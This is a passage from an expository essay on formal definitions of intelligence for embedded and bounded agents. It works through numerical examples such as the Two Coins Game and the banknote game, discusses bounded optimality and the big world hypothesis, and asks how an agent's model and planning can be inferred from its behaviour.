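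The change can reverse a ranking. Suppose robot A does a full day's work each day, but each morning has a 20 per cent chance of breaking down permanently before it starts. Robot B spends time on maintenance, so it does only 0.6 of a day's work but has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down. Without breakdowns, A would average 1 over ten days and B 0.6. With breakdowns, A averages 0.36 and B 0.54.

Orseau and Ring's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on the state of their neighbours. A designer sets the cells in a small square, and utility is 1 while a chosen pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. It may need to detect and avoid gliders, but it need not contain any representation of the goal of keeping the heart alive. The agent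 may also drift away from its original cells, so the boundary between agent and environment can be unclear.

The main weakness of Orseau and Ring's framework is ρ, which represents the behaviour of the whole universe. They admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it. Hibbard adds that the framework offers no way to calculate ρ, because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes. Leuenberger suggests a universal prior that favours short programs, updated on the agent's present state, but this brings back incomputability and the need to choose a reference machine.

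An embedded agent that predicts its future must also predict its own calculations. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by ranking initial programs by their results, regardless of how those programs handle self-reference. That is enough for a definition, but anyone building the agent must still solve the problem. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied a self-modifying agent that reasons in formal logic. They found that a naive design can put off an important task forever, because each version of the agent can rely on a later one to do it.

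### The big world hypothesis

An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of it and work out the consequences of every course of action. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains why an agent inside its environment cannot do this in any straightforward way. An exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the agent.

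Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Javed presented the idea at a 2023 seminar, described by the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023), and argued that such an agent cannot represent the best policy. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) conclude that a small agent must continually decide which information to take in, keep and discard.

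*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. If so, an agent trained in enough varied simulated worlds might learn the rules that generate the real world. The two ideas may be compatible, because an agent can know a world's rules without knowing its state. For example, the rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, but the grid is infinite. A cell's state one step ahead depends on a square of 9 cells, and its state 100 steps ahead can depend on 40,401 cells.

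Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalized the hypothesis in *The World Is Bigger!*. Their environments can simulate any algorithm, and the same local rule applies everywhere, as in the Game of Life. The agent is a finite part of the environment with an input, an output and an internal state. They prove that the size of its internal state limits its capacity. Adding memory raises this limit but does not remove it, so there are always patterns of behaviour the agent cannot produce.

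The agent has too few internal states to model everything around it. For example, an agent with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible internal states, but 2,000 binary cells around it have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements. On average, each internal state must stand for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, which the agent cannot tell apart. The agent might still have a perfect model if only a few arrangements ever occurred, so the argument applies to environments that are varied as well as large.

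Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Both terms are Kolmogorov complexities, and the second counts only the information that the past does not supply. If an agent's next actions take 500 bits to describe from scratch and 100 bits given its past, its interactivity is 400 bits. An agent that repeats itself endlessly scores close to 0 because both terms are small. An agent that acts by tossing coins also scores close to 0, because both terms are large and nearly equal. The environment itself serves as the reference machine, which avoids an arbitrary choice of machine but makes scores from different environments hard to compare.

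Lewandowski and colleagues prove that greater capacity allows greater interactivity and that, in a computable version of the measure, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. The second result follows almost directly from the definition. This version compares an agent's prediction errors with those of a copy that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops learning scores 0. The result doesn't show that such an agent would lose utility at other tasks. They suggest that an agent that can sustain high interactivity could also learn other behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, but they call this speculation.

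### Choosing what to model

In a large and varied world, an agent's model must be imperfect, and the agent has to choose which imperfections to accept. Suppose a delivery robot has room for one extra model. A cloud model would raise the accuracy of its cloud forecasts from 50 to 95 per cent, and each correct forecast saves 1 cent. A traffic model would raise the accuracy of its traffic forecasts from 50 to 70 per cent, and each correct forecast saves 10 cents. The cloud model is more accurate, but it saves only 0.45 cents more per forecast on average, while the traffic model saves 2 cents more.

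Expected utility achieved ranks the robot that models traffic above the one that models clouds, with no separate term for choosing well. A definition based on accurate prediction would rank them the other way round. Leaving out details may not reduce the utility achieved, as with value-equivalent models. If it does, more data may not help, because a true model might not fit in the agent's memory and so would not be among the models it considers.

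The best choice can also change over time. Suppose the robot works in four districts in turn, for 30 days each, and can store one detailed map. It earns $80 a day with the right map and $50 without it, and learning a map takes three days. If it keeps its first map forever, it averages $57.50 a day in the long run. If it replaces the map each time it moves, it averages $77.

A robot with enough memory for all four maps would eventually earn $80 every day. The robot that keeps relearning them earns $3 a day less forever, so its regret grows without limit. By the usual standard it never learns its environment, even if no program that fits in its memory could do better. Bounded optimality is a fairer standard because it compares the robot with the best program its machine can run.

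### Dependence on the machine

The best program depends on the machine. In the deadline example, the medium procedure is best on the original computer, and the exact procedure is best on a computer twice as fast. Universal intelligence also depends on a machine, but the choice of that reference machine is arbitrary. Here the machine is usually the one the agent runs on, so an evaluator can identify it without a theory of simplicity. Comparing a person with a computer is still difficult, because neither can run the other's program.

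Russell and Subramanian reduce the dependence with a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine k times faster, it would do at least as well as any program does on the original machine in every sufficiently complex environment. The same k must work for all rival programs and all these environments. They also show how to build a program that meets the standard without being designed for a particular deadline. It runs the best program for a short deadline, then the best for a deadline twice as long, and keeps doubling the deadline.

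A machine four times as fast, running the three procedures above, would finish the quick one after half a second and the exact one after 2.75 seconds. Its expected utility with the random deadline is 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. A program designed for the faster machine and this deadline would achieve 0.58. Meeting the standard means little if k is enormous, because a program that needs a machine a billion times faster has no practical use.

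Designers rarely know the bounded-optimal program. Russell and Subramanian found it for agents that run ready-made procedures in a fixed order, but did not try to identify the best chess program for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. They expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for more complex agents. They thought that a learning agent whose program is too small might have no stable best design, in which case it would have to keep rewriting itself.

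A bounded-optimal agent can still have little intelligence. A thermostat, for example, may run the best program its chip can hold and still do very little. Comparing agents requires the value V(l, M, E), which an evaluator can estimate by running each program l on its machine M in the chosen environments E. These estimates show which agent achieves more, but not how far each falls short of the best program its machine could run.

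## Whose expectation the definition should use

An expected utility is an average weighted by probabilities, which an evaluator could take from the agent's own model, from the true environment, or from a set of weights over many environments. The choice can change the result completely. Suppose the coins in the Two Coins Game land heads with probability 0.8, and the evaluator gives equal weight to these coins and to fair ones. Each player below makes the guess that looks best by their own estimate.

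| Player's estimate of p | Guess | Expected winnings by own model | With the true coins | With the evaluator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | $0.48 | $0.32 | $0.41 |
| 0.8 | 2 | $0.64 | $0.64 | $0.445 |
| 0 | 0 | $1.00 | $0.04 | $0.145 |

The player who is certain of two tails expects to win every round, but actually wins about one in 25.

### The agent's own model

The argument for using the agent's own model is that an agent can act only on the information it has, and it should not lose points for facts it could not have discovered. A doctor who prescribes the best treatment on the available evidence has decided well, even if the patient turns out to have an unknown allergy. It seems to follow that one should judge a choice by the probabilities the agent had when it chose.

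Raw expectations would favour optimists, as the table shows. Dividing each player's expected winnings by the most that anyone could expect to win under the same model removes this advantage. All three players then score 1, because each makes the best guess according to their own model. This score measures coherence, or how well an agent's choices fit its beliefs, regardless of whether those beliefs are sensible.

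The argument does not distinguish between the beliefs an agent has and the beliefs its evidence supports. If the player who expects tails has already watched hundreds of heads, ignorance no longer excuses the mistake, but the coherence score is still 1. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior is just as coherent when it sticks to one poor policy because its prior leads it to expect disaster from every alternative.

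Coherence is an even weaker test if the evaluator has to infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that such beliefs may fit even a purely random policy. For example, if an agent believes that 0, 1 and 2 heads are equally likely, guessing the number at random is as good as any other policy.

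### The true environment

An employer has reason to take the expectation under the true environment. The employer wants results, and the agent's beliefs affect results only through its actions, so the measure should be what those actions achieve where the agent works. By this measure, the player with the correct estimate ranks first and the player who expects tails ranks last.

Taking an expectation already removes luck in the tosses. Someone who guesses 0 and wins five rounds in a row still has an expected value of only 4 cents a round. But an agent can also be lucky that its policy suits its environment. A machine that can only guess 2 earns an average of 64 cents a round with these coins, as much as a player who discovered the bias by watching hundreds of tosses.

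This kind of luck decides who survives Legg and Hutter's game with twenty $10 notes. Saying yes to a note wins it, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the 13th. For simplicity, suppose the sensible player says yes every time and a dim player says yes to every note but the 13th. The table adds two other versions of the game that look the same for the first 12 notes.

| Version of the game | Always yes | No to the 13th note only |
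|---|---|---|
| No gun | 20 notes | 19 notes |
| Yes to the 13th note is fatal | 12 notes, then death | 19 notes |
| No to the 13th note is fatal | 20 notes | 12 notes, then death |

In Legg and Hutter's version, the dim player collects more money and survives. They still call "yes" the most intelligent answer "given what you know". They also say that an intelligent agent takes the actions that "we would expect" to be most likely to succeed. The first phrase refers to the player's expectations and the second to the evaluator's, and these agree only if both would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

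### The evaluator's weights

Legg and Hutter's solution is to average over many environments, with weights of 2^(−K) that favour simple ones. An agent that uses Occam's razor correctly then scores well on average, even if the razor sometimes makes it fail.

If each gun again takes 10 extra bits to describe, the version without a gun has 1,024 times the weight of each version with one. Each player dies in one of the two versions with a gun, so the deaths cancel out. Across those two versions, "always yes" collects 32 notes and its rival collects 31. "Always yes" also leads by one note in the version without a gun, which counts 1,024 times, so its total lead is 1,025 notes.

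The deaths cancel only if both versions of the armed questioner have the same weight. If the evaluator's reference machine can describe the version who shoots at yes in one bit fewer, that version's weight doubles. "Always yes" then stays ahead only if a player's life is worth less than 1,018 notes, or $10,180. Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward keeps "always yes" ahead, because a player who dies can then lose no more than the notes still on the table.

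Averaging removes some luck under almost any weights. With fair coins, the machine that can only guess 2 would earn 25 cents a round, while a player who learns from the tosses would earn 50 cents in the long run. With the biased coins, both earn 64 cents. The learner therefore ranks higher under any weights that include fair coins. In the banknote game, however, nothing in the first 12 rounds reveals the gun, and each answer is better in some version, so the choice of weights decides which player ranks higher.

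The choice of weights also matters when neither agent learns. In the first table, the player who always guesses 2 leads the player who always guesses 1 by 44.5 cents to 41. If fair coins had 75 per cent of the weight, the player who guesses 1 would lead by 45.5 cents to 34.8.

The evaluator's average is also a subjective expectation, because it equals the expected utility that someone who believed in those weights would assign to the agent's policy. An agent built with the evaluator's prior therefore has an unearned advantage. Dominitz and Manski classify universal intelligence as a form of Bayesian decision theory, with Legg and Hutter's weights as the subjective probabilities. They also quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who called situations in which one decision rule is best everywhere "rare and uninteresting". Comparing agents therefore usually requires some judgement about how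 to weight the environments.

### What makes a set of possibilities realistic?

Dominitz and Manski judge intelligence at an earlier stage, by an agent's ability to specify a realistic set of possible environments. They don't regard computing speed as intelligence, since an abacus that helps people calculate isn't more intelligent than its users. They also note that decision theory neither questions an agent's preferences nor calls one reasonable decision criterion more intelligent than another.

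The set can be too small, because of what Manski calls "incredible certitude", or so large that it ignores credible information, which the paper associates with a "nihilist". The table applies this to the Two Coins Game. A guess is dominated if another guess is at least as good for every coin considered and better for at least one.

| Values of p considered | Dominated guesses | Guess with the smallest maximum regret |
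|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 0 and 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 and 1 | 2 |
| 0.55 to 0.9 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | None | All three tie |

If the true value is 0.8, a player who is sure of 0.6 wrongly rules out the best guess. A player who considers every value from 0 to 1 can't rule out any guess, and minimax regret doesn't help, because each guess could lose every round when another would have won every round. A player who considers only values from 0.55 to 0.9 still can't tell whether 1 or 2 is better. But guessing 2 can cost at most 19 cents a round compared with the best guess, while guessing 1 can cost 63 cents, so 2 is the minimax-regret choice.

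This account depends on what "realistic" means, and Dominitz and Manski admit that telling an agent to be realistic "just transfers vagueness" from one word to another. If a realistic set is one that contains the truth and little else, the ideal set contains only the truth. A player who picks 0.8 on a hunch then scores perfectly, so luck again affects the score.

Statisticians call a set of possibilities credible if it has a high subjective probability, but this presupposes a longer list to select the set from. Dominitz and Manski add that probabilities must sum to 1, so anyone who thinks of a new possibility and takes it seriously has to lower the probability of the old ones. The original set then looks less credible to them than it does to someone who never thought of the new possibility.

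A track record would be easier to check. An evaluator could pose many problems, ask for ranges that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time, and, among the agents that meet that standard, prefer the one with the narrowest ranges. This is probably the most practical meaning of "realistic". But an agent could do well on election polls and badly on medical trials, so the evaluator must still decide which problems to include and how to weight them.

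In Dominitz and Manski's procedure, researchers work out what the data imply with minimal assumptions, then add stronger assumptions step by step to see how far each one narrows the range of possible conclusions. Dominitz and Manski call this process "enlightening, we dare say intelligent". It makes the assumptions visible, but two careful researchers can still stop at different points. In climate science, there is only one climate history, and several models fit it reasonably well. Manski and colleagues proposed in 2021 to keep the leading models and choose among policies by minimax regret. Dominitz and Manski insist that the simplest climate model need not be the most credible, whereas an evaluator who weighted the models by 2^(−K) would give it the most weight.

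### Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis

An agent can have a realistic set of possibilities and still choose badly from it. Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction.

Chen argues that intelligence requires an agent to benefit from its predictions. Prediction alone is not enough, because a weather-forecasting system would then count as intelligent, and two people may both foresee rain when only one takes an umbrella. Benefit alone is not enough either, because it leaves out how the agent chose its action. Suppose two people both foresee a good olive harvest. One cuts back on olive oil until the price falls, and the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out. Chen considers the second person more intelligent, although their predictions are the same.

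Chen divides prediction into a slow, self-started kind that simulates consequences and a fast kind that responds to events, as when someone dodges a truck. Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability", which consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be.

This definition correctly denies credit to the dim player in the banknote game, who survives without predicting the gun. It is less fair to the sensible player, who dies because of a reasonable but false prediction. To give that player credit, an evaluator would have to average over other versions of the game, which again requires weights.

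Chen also allows that an agent with inaccurate predictions can be highly intelligent if it thinks of many possible actions. This weakens the definition's central requirement, because someone who thinks of ten plans but misjudges their consequences has no reliable way to pick the good one.

Chen suggests using simulated worlds to test people and machines on the same scale. In one, the tester controls the weather and asks a laundry robot when to hang out the clothes and when to bring them in. The tester scores prediction by the robot's answers and benefit by how damp the clothes are at the end, and must then decide how to combine the two scores. If one agent scores 0.9 for prediction and 0.2 for benefit, and another scores 0.5 for each, the first ranks higher when the scores are averaged (0.55 to 0.50) but lower when they are multiplied (0.18 to 0.25). Averaging also counts useful predictions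 twice, since they already raise the benefit, and gives credit for predictions that the agent never uses.

Chen concluded in early 2026 that the AI agents in wide commercial use could not be considered intelligent, because they lacked self-started prediction or gainability. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against this conclusion, because the models that did well had to work out the goals of unfamiliar games for themselves.

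### Splitting the score between model and planning

Chen's approach is appealing because players with opposite faults can have similar total scores. Suppose one player knows that the coins land heads with probability 0.8 but guesses at random, and wins 33.3 cents a round. Another estimates the probability at 0.6, plans perfectly with that estimate, and wins 32 cents by guessing 1. Their scores nearly match, but the first player needs to learn how to use a model and the second needs a better estimate.

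A natural way to split the score is to ask what a perfect planner would earn with the player's model:

loss from model = value of the best policy − value of the policy the model recommends

loss from planning = value of the policy the model recommends − value the player achieves

All these values are for the true coins, and the two losses add up to the player's regret.

| Player | Winnings a round | Loss from model | Loss from planning |
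|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 0.8, guesses at random | 33.3 cents | 0 | 30.7 cents |
| Estimate 0.6, plans perfectly | 32.0 cents | 32.0 cents | 0 |
| Estimate 0.6, guesses at random | 33.3 cents | 32.0 cents | −1.3 cents |

The player in the last row has both faults but wins more than the perfect planner with the same estimate. The loss from planning is negative because following this model is worse than guessing at random.

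The split also depends on which fault one corrects first. If the player with both faults corrects its estimate first, it gains nothing while its guesses remain random, then gains 30.7 cents when it learns to plan. If it learns to plan first, it loses 1.3 cents, then gains 32 cents when it corrects its estimate. The total improvement is the same either way, but there is no unique way to divide it between the two corrections.

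Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, also looked for faults that a total can hide. They measured how much information an agent's state and action share with the state that follows, as a fraction of the total information in all three. They disturbed simulated running robots in eight ways, for example by changing the forces on them or adding noise to their observations. A monitor that combined this measure with three related ones detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, while one that used only the reward detected 44 per cent. The measure is useful for detecting problems, but it ignores the agent's goal, so it can't show which agent achieves more.

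### Can behaviour reveal the parts?

An evaluator must know the agent's model to calculate the split. In the Two Coins Game, 1 is the best guess for any estimate between 1/3 and 2/3, so a perfect planner who always guesses 1 could have any of these estimates. A player who makes the same guesses might instead know that the coins are biased and calculate badly, or might have a goal other than winning.

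Changing the prizes gives the evaluator more information. Suppose a correct guess of 1 always pays a dollar, and the evaluator gradually raises the prize for guessing 2. A player who plans perfectly and has an estimate of 0.6 switches when this prize passes $1.33, because that estimate makes one head 1.33 times as likely as two. With an estimate of 0.8, the player would switch at 50 cents. But a player who knows the true probability and always undervalues the prize for two heads by the right factor would also switch at $1.33. So the evaluator can infer the estimate only by assuming that the player plans well.

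Richens and colleagues' method for recovering a model from an agent's choices needs a similar assumption. Their original theorem requires the agent to act nearly optimally in the true environment. If the agent instead acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the method recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. They warn that planning errors may cause the method to underestimate what an agent knows. Cifuentes showed that the agent only needs to succeed at goals that can be achieved in just two ways. This greatly reduces the number of goals, but the agent must still be competent at them.

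People face the same ambiguity when they explain behaviour. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people explained an agent's actions without knowing what it wanted or whether its beliefs were accurate. They rated preferences and false beliefs more highly as explanations than inconsistency over time, which is a fault in planning. A computer model that inferred the agent's properties produced the same three most likely explanations.

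Even perfect planning and correct predictions in one environment may not reveal what an agent believes about another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned that one treatment works for exactly 60 per cent of patients and a second for exactly 40 per cent. The AI then meets patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. It might have a model in which the first treatment now works for 80 per cent of patients and the second for 20 per cent, or one in which the first works for 40 per cent and the second for 80 per cent. Both models fit the earlier observations perfectly, but they lead to opposite prescriptions.

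Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision in the new environment. In this example, the AI could believe that the usual treatment's advantage is anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

### The behaviourist reply

Legg and Hutter avoid this problem because their measure needs only the agent's performance. They call their approach "unabashedly functional". The philosopher Ned Block objected to such approaches by imagining a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation but only looks up its answers in an enormous table. John Searle's "Chinese room" argument also concerns a system that appears intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding has no practical importance if it never affects performance, and that if it does affect performance in some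 well-defined situation, their measure already includes it.

Averaging over a wide range of environments is a good answer to the case of the player who knows the coins but guesses at random. The range includes games that reward the player for stating the probability of heads, and doing well in those games raises the average score. If the player guesses at random in every environment, the knowledge never helps with anything. The answer is weaker for a narrow test, such as a single game with one pair of coins, where knowledge that would help elsewhere doesn't affect the score.

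Separating the parts also helps an engineer improve the player, even if the engineer ranks agents by performance alone. Replacing the random guesses with good planning would raise the winnings from 33.3 to 64 cents, whereas collecting more data would not raise them.

Engineers can examine a program's internal activity as well as its behaviour. One method is to train a "probe", a program that learns to read facts about the environment, such as the positions of pieces in a game, from the activity of a neural network. Richens and colleagues note that a probe may find knowledge that planning errors hide from behavioural tests. But if the probe succeeds, it may be unclear whether the agent already had a model of the environment or the probe learned it during its own training.
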